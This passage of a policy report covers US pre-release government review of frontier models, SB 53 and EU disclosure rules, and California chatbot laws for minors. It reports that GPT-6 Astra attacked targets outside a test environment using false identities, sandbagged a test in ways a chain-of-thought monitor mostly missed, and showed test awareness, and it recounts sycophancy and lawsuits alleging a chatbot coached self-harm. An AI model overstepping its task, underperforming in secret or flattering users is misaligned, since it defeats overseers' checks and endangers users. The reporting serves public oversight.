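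Its critique, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, focuses more on who was using the power and against whom. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department's reasons may have been unrelated to that dispute, but when one part of a government is already trying to punish a company, a sudden restriction by another will look like retaliation unless officials explain their evidence.

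### GPT-5.6 and the 20 approved partners

In the first week of June, before any of this happened, OpenAI said that it would follow the new order and let the government review its models (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Shortly before the launch, it showed officials its plans and what the models could do. The officials asked for a limited preview first, and OpenAI agreed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, puts the number of partners in the preview at about 20.

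Accounts differ slightly on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. But Altman told his staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information that McNeal (2026) cites in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI was trying to make the model generally available as fast as it could.

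OpenAI also objected to making this kind of process the default, as Stratfor noted in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the models to the public the next day, 13 days later than it had planned.

Officials made an informal request, and OpenAI accepted it. The process described in the order did not exist yet, as the 60 days for creating the tests and the framework ran until about 1 August. The order mentioned early access for trusted partners, but as something that developers and the government would arrange together. It did not provide for final government approval of a release.

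The delay probably helped safety somewhat, because the private red-teamers testing GPT-5.6's safeguards had not finished by 26 June. The value of the government's own review is harder to judge, because OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 contains no findings from CAISI and officials have not explained how the concerns they had on 26 June were resolved by 8 July.

### GPT-6 Astra and the autumn accord

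GPT-6 Astra was a more obvious candidate for review than GPT-5.6 because OpenAI itself gave it the highest cyber rating, Critical. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), starting with selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*).

The rollout looked much like the one for GPT-5.6, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government requested the staged release or OpenAI chose it for its own reasons. A full 30 days of government access before 3 September would have had to start by 4 August, the day White House staff went through the framework with companies. That is possible, and the order also allows shorter reviews.

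The same uncertainty applies to GPT-6.1. Hale (2026) reports that OpenAI pulled the model's release in late September amid security worries.

On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding".

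A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on 15 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The group has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that it commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that the task force is focusing on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. Current law includes export controls, which Commerce used in June and could use again.

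### Is this licensing?

Around the time of the signing, the White House denied on social media that it was conducting oversight of AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The administration can also cite the clause in the order to support this position. A summary from the House Republican Policy Committee, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the purpose as an "early look" that will make the government more aware of security risks.

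The Center for American Progress argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice, without authority from Congress. It says officials now set the standard for a model, help decide who gets it early, and tell the company when everyone else may have it, though no single step amounts to licensing. It sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI accepted a limited release two weeks after the Commerce Department imposed those controls.

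OpenAI had agreed to government reviews a week before the controls, so fear of being treated like Anthropic cannot explain that decision. But that fear may well explain why OpenAI went further three weeks later and gave up a planned public launch, since it had just seen Anthropic lose its newest product overnight.

Whether the system is voluntary is disputed, and the answer depends on what the government would do if a developer refused. If it would impose an export control rather than let the launch go ahead, the developer needs permission, whatever the order calls the system. No company is known to have tested this, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to be the first.

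Lawyers at Ropes & Gray expect developers to face pressure to join even if no official threatens them. A voluntary scheme tends to become the standard of reasonable care when most of an industry joins it, and a developer that stayed out could damage its reputation.

An analysis in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully and formally require review before release without a statute, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt. Informal requests are harder to challenge. When a company agrees to wait, there may be no formal decision for a judge to review, and a company that wants good relations with the government is unlikely to sue.

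That gives officials room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress says they could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while turning down its Democratic counterpart, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that either has happened, but it would be difficult to find out because the criteria are secret and the partners' names are unpublished. When Trump signed the order, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, warned that open-ended orders like this one could lead to official control over other aspects of AI, including content.

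Other critics think the order does too little. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights is more hopeful. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), it argues that a workable compulsory system would need a government test for dangerous capabilities, and that such a test is a firmer basis than Biden's order provided.

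The two groups of critics disagree less than they seem to. The Center for American Progress also wants the executive branch to be able to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, if Congress writes the power into law and requires disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It objects to a president using such a power without those limits.

### The security case for waiting

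In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Brianna Rosen and Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy link the order to the growing cyber capabilities of frontier models. A model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find and repair many. Giving defenders the model first helps reduce that advantage.

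To support that head start, the order created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can search for flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. It also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including access to covered models where appropriate. These organisations rarely have the staff to test a new model themselves.

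Government testers may also know things that a developer does not. Unlike OpenAI, the NSA can judge whether a model's new ability would matter in a real attack, because it has classified information about foreign hackers' methods and about weaknesses in US military networks.

How much a delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. Two weeks might be enough to repair a browser, which updates itself, but not the old control systems in a water plant. Stratfor warned on 30 June that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. If a Chinese open model with similar abilities appears a few months later, attackers will get those abilities anyway, though defenders will have had those months to prepare.

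This argument supports giving defenders a short, predictable head start much more than it supports keeping the rules secret. A hacker would learn almost nothing if the government published the length of the review, the type of model it covers and how a company can appeal. There is a stronger case for keeping the details of the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them.

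### Compulsory review in China

China requires government approval before release, which the US order expressly does not. Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, providers of services to the public in mainland China must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a public chatbot needs clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, after regulators had cleared it and several rivals. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services.

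Much of what Chinese developers have to pass is public. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks and requires providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics.

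The first group of risks in the standard is violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the political system. Other risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The tests mainly cover what a chatbot tells the public, so a Chinese chatbot could pass the review even if it were able to break into computers, which is what the NSA tests for.

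China's system avoids some of the problems that critics see in the American one, because developers know that they need approval, which authority gives it and roughly what standard they must meet. It also shows how Thierer's warning about content could apply in practice, since a government that must approve every chatbot can use that power to decide what chatbots may say about the government.

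## Publishing what was tested and found

Outsiders learn little from the US government's reviews, so most of what they know about a new model comes from its developer. California and the EU both require developers to disclose their tests and results. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that California requires public reports, while the EU AI Act relies mainly on disclosure to regulators.

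### Who gets which document

| Who receives it | What they get | When | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, under SB 53 | Transparency report, which can be a system card | On or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | Trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law protects |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summary of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The full assessment |
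| The EU's AI Office | Technical documentation of the model | On request | Nothing the Act lists, though officials must keep trade secrets confidential |
| The AI Office, from signatories of the Code of Practice | Safety report on a model with systemic risk | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Only what national security law protects |
| Businesses that build on the model, in the EU | Information on its capabilities and limits | When they plan to use it; under the Code, answers to further requests normally within 14 days | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
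| Copyright holders and the public, in the EU | Summary of the content used for training | By the time of release | Individual works and other fine detail |

A restricted preview usually counts as a release under California's SB 53, so the report the law requires is due when the preview begins, even if the public launch is weeks away.

The technical documentation the EU requires includes details that developers of closed models rarely publish, such as the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The public has no right to see this documentation. Signatories of the Code have to publish a summary of their safety report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which leaves them a lot of discretion.

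Business customers need information partly because they have their own duties under the AI Act. They also need to know which protections come with the model. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it monitors the model for unauthorised actions in ChatGPT, Codex and one of its interfaces for software developers, but not in another, Chat Completions. Companies can receive automatic alerts when the monitor detects a possible problem.

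The AI Office has created a template for summarizing training content for copyright holders. A provider must name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them, with a shorter list for small companies. It must also disclose whether it trained on its users' data. A newspaper could use the summary to check whether its website was a major source, but a novelist could not use it to check for a particular book. Models on the EU market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027, and the Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026.

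### Checking the Astra card against SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists eleven items for the transparency report. The first seven apply to every frontier developer and the last four only to large ones. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model, so it met the deadline.

| SB 53 item | In the Astra card? | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
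| Developer's website | Present | The card is on OpenAI's own site |
| A way for people to contact the developer | Absent | |
| Release date | Present | 3 September 2026 |
| Supported languages | Absent | |
| Types of output | Absent | Tests with images as input, but no list of outputs |
| Intended uses | Thin | Scattered references to programming, office work, health and defensive security |
| General restrictions on use | Thin | A ban on malicious activity, stricter limits for minors and vetted access to sensitive abilities, all in separate chapters |
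| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Present | Long chapters on cyber and biological risks, and tests of whether the model evades control |
| Results of those assessments | Present | Scores, pass marks and many caveats |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Present | Findings from five named organisations; four red-teaming companies remain anonymous |
| Other steps taken under the safety framework | Present | Safeguards, security controls and restrictions on internal use |

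OpenAI therefore left out three of the seven basic facts and scattered two others. The omissions matter little for safety, and OpenAI could answer that other pages on its website cover them. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as strong in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, which comes close to a list of intended uses. But SB 53 calls for one report containing every item. The report can be part of a larger document, but the law has no provision for spreading the information across a website. OpenAI could have added a list of languages to the card, which has 36 tables and 99 figures, including those in its later appendices.

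Apart from the missing risk tiers, OpenAI did much better on the four items for large developers. The card is especially useful on the limits of outside testing. Apollo Research had only three days, and could read the model's chain of thought on two of them. UK AISI ran out of time to test how well Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent.

The card also gives some information about the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's launch announcements did not mention. According to the card, an internal Safeguards Report informed the group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI does not disclose what the group recommended, and the card does not mention the board's Safety and Security Committee.

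### What a careful reader can find

In its launch post, OpenAI advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The card has the same score, with a warning that it may be inflated because Astra had probably seen some old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from its training data. OpenAI also built a version of the test with flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on that version was 31.5%, though OpenAI scored the two tests somewhat differently.

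OpenAI also disclosed problems with its browser and biology tests that few people outside the company could have discovered. Astra first attacked the browser successfully after 29 hours, but experts later found that this version lacked some of the normal protections. Astra then needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In biology, OpenAI retired a test partly because some earlier versions of the model had inferred from a variable's name that each question had exactly one right answer.

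The most worrying outside result is harder to find because OpenAI left it out of the seven-point overview that begins the card. That overview describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. Its methods included inventing false identities and trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, so it is unclear whether it would do the same in reality. Even so, the result contrasts with OpenAI's own test with planted targets, in which Astra attacked none.

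Comparing one card with the next is also difficult. OpenAI's dated log of corrections helps, but it does not include an explanation for every change to the tests. The virology test had 350 questions in the GPT-5.6 card and 322 in the Astra card, so the two models' scores, 55.5% and 55.8%, may not be strictly comparable.

### How OpenAI scores on disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, based mainly at Stanford, scores companies on whether they disclose 100 specific things about a leading model and how they built and distributed it. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues report that the average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023. Six months later it was 58, partly because companies gave the researchers information they had never published before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a latest average of 40. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing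 power, how people used their models and what effects the models had.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new questions, made several old ones harder, and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. The fall therefore doesn't mean that companies disclosed a third less.

Comparing OpenAI only with the other companies in every edition of the index avoids the second problem. Stanford University (2025) reports that OpenAI ranked second of these six companies in 2023 and second-to-last in 2025. Meta fell from first to last after releasing its main Llama 4 model without a technical report. OpenAI submitted its own information about its o3 model for the 2025 index, so the researchers did not simply overlook what it had published. But o3 came out before SB 53 took effect, so the ranking is little evidence of whether the law has improved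 OpenAI's reporting.

OpenAI did much better in a study of the 2023 White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the public behaviour of 16 companies against a detailed guide based on the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, against an average of 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it disclosed nothing about it.

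The two results are compatible because the studies measure different things. The White House commitments concern safety tests, public reports and rewards for people who find flaws, all areas where OpenAI publishes a lot. The transparency index also covers data, computing power and the effects of models on society, areas where OpenAI publishes little.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader than either. It uses 37 indicators in six areas, only one of which is disclosure. Fortune (2025) reported that, for the previous edition, a panel of AI academics and governance experts examined public material and companies' survey answers. In July 2026 OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, or 2.28 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Its best grade in any area was a B- for information sharing, where Anthropic received a B+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even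 as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute also found that the largest developers had weakened important safety commitments.

### Why companies leave things out

Some secrecy protects people. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra had broken into and the details of how it did so, because the manufacturers might not have fixed the flaws yet. OpenAI also withheld three biological attack scenarios that it uses to test its safeguards, but showed them to selected outside experts.

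Companies also want to protect their trade secrets. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, training data or computing power. Competition is a plausible reason, since rivals could learn from such details which methods to copy. OpenAI still discloses very little of this. In the Astra card, it describes the training data only as "diverse datasets" that it filtered, partly to reduce personal information. SB 53's transparency report doesn't have to cover training data, so OpenAI doesn't have to explain the omission there, but a separate California law requires developers to post documentation about it.

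Legal risk gives companies another reason to publish less. Authors and newspapers have sued OpenAI over its use of their work, and a detailed list of training data would help them prove their case. SB 53's ban on misleading statements and California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, which cites OpenAI's own policies, may also make companies more cautious.

### When the published results may be wrong

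A developer can publish its results honestly and still mislead readers if the test did not measure what it was supposed to. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its chain of thought detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of Astra's samples showed signs of test awareness, so Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about how it would normally behave.

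Readers also have to trust that the company has reported its results accurately. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed its law on independent verifiers, but developers don't have to hire one.

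### Confidential reports and whistleblowers

Confidential reports let a company give officials information that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. In the EU, the AI Office can compare a developer's full safety report with its public claims. California's Office of Emergency Services gets only summaries, which cover only risks from internal use. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. A developer that blacks out part of a public report has to keep the full version, so an investigator could later check the reasons given for the redactions.

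Employees may know about tests that a company left out of its reports. SB 53 protects those whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, they can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them, and an employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

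Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and normally pass reports to their directors every quarter. These reports could give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee another source of information.

The protection has some large gaps. It does not cover telling a journalist, so an employee who thinks the public has been misled has to persuade an official first. Late changes to the bill also removed contractors from the protections, according to the California Assembly, although many of the people who test safeguards work for outside companies, including the four unnamed ones that tested Astra. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Leaving a bad result out of a voluntary blog post might be misleading without being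 clearly illegal.

The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025, and the EU's general rules against retaliation have covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026. California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports every year, starting in 2027.

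## Protecting consumers, above all minors

California's SB 53 covers single disasters, so it does not apply when a teenager dies after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Families have sued over such deaths under ordinary product-safety law. Officials first used consumer law and public pressure, and California then passed two laws on companion chatbots, in 2025 and 2026.

### What the families allege

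Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached Adam on methods of self-harm and that OpenAI had put profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o, WJBC reported. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as he did, according to a press release from the California Senate. His parents also say that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued.

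OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. Much of both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous answers in between.

Seven more lawsuits followed in California courts on 6 November 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide, one of them aged 17. In the other three, users say ChatGPT drew them into delusions or a mental-health crisis. In December the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the paranoia of her son, who killed her and then himself.

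Most of these claims treat ChatGPT as a defective product that OpenAI sold without adequate warnings. The families have to show that the defect helped cause the death, which is difficult when the user was already ill. They may also have to overcome a free-speech defence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's case against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, to proceed. The judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, so those cases produced no final ruling on the question. By early 2026 no jury had decided a case against OpenAI over a user's death.

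### What officials asked for in 2025

On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raine family sued, 44 attorneys general wrote to the main American AI companies about child safety (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders*, 2025). They mainly demanded that the companies adopt policies with guardrails against sexualising children. They told the companies that they "will be held accountable" for their decisions (Engadget, *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*), and admitted that governments had been too slow to deal with social media.

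The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote separately to OpenAI's board on 5 September. Their ongoing review of its restructuring gave them more power over the company than other states' attorneys general had. They called the recent deaths unacceptable and said that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices", according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). California's Rob Bonta later said he was encouraged by OpenAI's response, but noted that the restructuring gave the company a reason beyond user safety to make changes (Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)).

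Five days after that letter, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC (2025) asked how they:

- make money from users' engagement
- process what users type and generate answers
- develop and approve chatbot characters
- test and monitor for harm before and after release
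- reduce harm, particularly to children
- tell users and parents about features, intended audience, risks and data collection
- enforce their own rules, including age limits
- use or share personal information from conversations

The companies had 45 days to reply, according to PPC Land. They had to answer, but the FTC used a power meant for studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. It does not appear to have published any findings. On 30 September 2026, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported a newer, separate FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

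The most detailed demands came on 9 December 2025, from 42 attorneys general. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the signatories, who did not include California's. They addressed 13 companies and brands, and were concerned about sycophantic answers and "delusional" ones, which are false or likely to mislead, for instance because the chatbot pretends to be human. The Attorneys General (2025) gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to 16 measures:

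1. Adopt policies on such answers, and train the people who rate answers during a model's training to follow them.
2. Test models for such answers before release.
3. Recall a product if the company cannot stop dangerous answers.
4. Keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where people type.
5. Adopt policies against "dark patterns", which manipulate users.
6. Separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue.
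7. Name the executives responsible, and make safety part of how the company judges its staff and leaders.
8. Accept independent audits and child-safety assessments that regulators can see, and let outsiders test models before release and publish without the company's approval.
9. Publish incidents, response times, fixes and statistics on complaints.
10. Tell users directly if they may have received harmful answers.
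11. Report on training data and on areas where models may be biased, sycophantic or delusional.
12. Commit to publishing safety results before launch.
13. Give employees, contractors and users safe ways to raise concerns.
14. Prevent unlawful answers that encourage children towards grooming, drugs, violence, self-harm or secrecy from their parents.
15. Publish rules on when the company will tell mental-health professionals, police or parents about a dangerous conversation.
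16. Adapt conversations to the user's age.

Joint letters like this have no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* pointed out. But the signatories argued that the companies might already be breaking state laws on defective products, unfair practices, children's privacy and unlicensed mental-health advice. Each attorney general could sue on those grounds.

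OpenAI had already promised most of what some of the measures asked for. In May 2025, after it had to withdraw a GPT-4o update, it said it would test for sycophancy. Other measures went well beyond its practice. The eighth, for example, would end arrangements like METR's later agreement with OpenAI, under which the company approved the text of METR's report. The tenth is hard to apply as written because the definition of "delusional" covers almost any factual mistake.

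### Age prediction, parental controls and routing

OpenAI introduced its main protections between September 2025 and January 2026. They depend on knowing which users are minors, and most chatbot developers had done no more to find out than ask for a date of birth.

OpenAI introduced **age prediction** in ChatGPT in most countries on 20 January 2026. A model estimates whether the user is an adult or a minor, based on the age they gave, how long the account has existed, when they are usually active and how they use the service over time. If the estimate is under 18, or OpenAI is not confident, the account gets the version for teenagers. An adult placed there by mistake can prove their age through an outside company, for example with a selfie.

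This lets most adults avoid showing a document, but it requires OpenAI to analyse everyone's behaviour. Adults it mistakes for minors must either accept a more limited product or submit a picture of their face, which could be stolen. Identity documents carry the same risk. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, said hackers had probably obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, sent in to settle disputes about their age.

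For **users under 18**, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for teenagers to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety before other goals, such as intellectual freedom, and encourage them to seek support from people offline.

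Altman acknowledged in September 2025 that these aims conflict. He said ChatGPT should help an adult novelist with a story that includes a suicide but refuse the same request from a teenager. The drawback is that a 17-year-old writer with no mental-health problem is refused too.

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. A parent and a teenager can link their accounts if both agree. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off memory, voice and image generation, and keep the teenager's conversations out of training, but cannot read them. When OpenAI's software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and alert the parent if they see signs of acute distress. OpenAI had promised such alerts in early September (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*).

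A teenager can avoid all this by refusing to link accounts, or by logging out or opening a new account after linking. Soon after the controls launched, Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* bypassed them within minutes, and an alert about a test conversation took about a day to reach the parent's account. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that in another test, two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but parents should not rely on alerts that can fail this easily.

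Since September 2025 OpenAI has routed messages that show signs of distress, from adults as well as minors, to a reasoning model, which takes longer to answer and follows safety rules more consistently. It routes each message separately, so the model can change partway through a conversation. Some paying customers objected because OpenAI was switching them from the model they had chosen without asking.

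In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 followed its rules 91% of the time in a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company wrote the rules and chose the conversations, so this shows progress against its own standard. It had admitted in August that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, the kind described in the lawsuits.

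None of this shows whether fewer people come to harm. To find out, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare those who had the protections with those who did not. OpenAI has the conversations, but it would have to link them to medical records or deaths, and many users would object.

### False alarms among 1.2 billion users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. If the share is the same among the 1.2 billion users OpenAI reported in September 2026, the number is now about 1.8 million, or fewer if some people have several accounts.

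A detector has to find those 1.8 million among almost 1.2 billion others. Suppose it recognises 90% of them. The number of false alarms depends on the share of the others it wrongly flags. Both error rates below are illustrative assumptions, and 0.1% would be very good for software that reads ordinary conversation.

| Each week | Detector wrongly flags 1% of other users | Detector wrongly flags 0.1% of other users |
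|---|---|---|
| Users it correctly flags | 1.62 million | 1.62 million |
| Users it misses | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| False alarms | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 12% | 57% |

The first detector is correct about 99% of the time, but seven of every eight alarms are false because so few users are planning suicide. The people wrongly flagged would include novelists, nurses, worried friends and students reading *Hamlet*.

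Whether that is acceptable depends on what OpenAI does after an alarm. A message with a helpline number would only briefly irritate a novelist, so OpenAI can show it after weak evidence. An alert to a parent can reveal something the teenager was not ready to discuss, and a visit from the police can be frightening or dangerous, so a person needs to check the case before either happens. If staff spent two minutes on each of the first detector's 13.6 million weekly alarms, OpenAI would need more than 11,000 full-time reviewers. It can check alarms from teenagers with linked accounts because there are far fewer of those alarms.

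### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

Newsom signed California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. Its definition, reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts customer-service bots and some video-game characters. ChatGPT is not marketed as a companion, but the definition depends on what a chatbot can do. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

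On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*, it would have kept a companion chatbot away from children unless it was "not foreseeably capable of" encouraging self-harm, offering therapy or having sexually explicit conversations. Newsom feared the bill would amount to a ban on minors' use. His fear was reasonable because no developer can show that a large language model is incapable of saying a particular thing.

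Less than a year later, on 10 September 2026, he signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It replaces the parts of SB 243 that apply only to minors and leaves the rest in place. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text.

| Subject | SB 243, since January 2026 | Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a child | A user the company knows is a minor | The company must determine every user's age or protect everyone as a child |
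| Time | A reminder to take a break every three hours | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day |
| Memory and push notifications | No rule | Off by default |
| Suicide risk | A published protocol and referrals to crisis services, for users of all ages | For children, also an alert to a linked parent or a quick connection to a helpline when a threat is credible and imminent |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures against explicit images and against telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | Also reasonable measures against simulated romance |
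| Outside checks | Yearly reports to the state on crisis referrals, from July 2027 | A risk assessment before release; an independent audit by January 2029 and every two years after that |
| Penalties | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Prosecutors can seek $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one; families can sue for actual harm |

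Only a parent can change the defaults on time, memory and notifications. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay on, so even a 17-year-old is limited to two hours a day. For teenagers of 16 and over, the law allows some saving of conversations, provided the company does not use them to build a lasting profile. The rule on memory fits OpenAI's admission that safeguards weaken in long conversations, since a chatbot that stores months of a user's despairing messages has more context that can influence its replies.

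A company must also take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from doing 14 things with a child. These include encouraging disordered eating, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support and helping to hide its use from parents. Another is "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". An update like the April 2025 one to GPT-4o could therefore break the law from July 2027 if it reached children. In 2025, that update went against only OpenAI's own view of how ChatGPT should behave.

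Under California's chatbot statute, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the company can alert a linked parent or offer the child a direct connection to a helpline. It must contact a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported a stricter requirement, that companies would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

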